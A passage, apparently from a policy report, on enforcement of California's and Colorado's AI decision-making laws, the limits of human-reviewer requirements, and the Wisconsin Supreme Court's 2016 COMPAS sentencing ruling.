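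Enforcement may be light at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and complains that this promise isn't binding. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, and *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Skadden, 2026) describes a federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws.

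California's rules and Article 22 both depend heavily on whether a person is involved, so a company can sometimes avoid them by adding a reviewer. California tries to prevent token reviews by requiring reviewers to be able to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. Still, Lee and colleagues cite Ben Green's finding that governments have repeatedly used human oversight to justify systems whose underlying problems remained.

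Neither Colorado's nor California's list includes bail or sentencing, so defendants have to depend on the courts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing even though its developer kept the weights secret. The court ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits.
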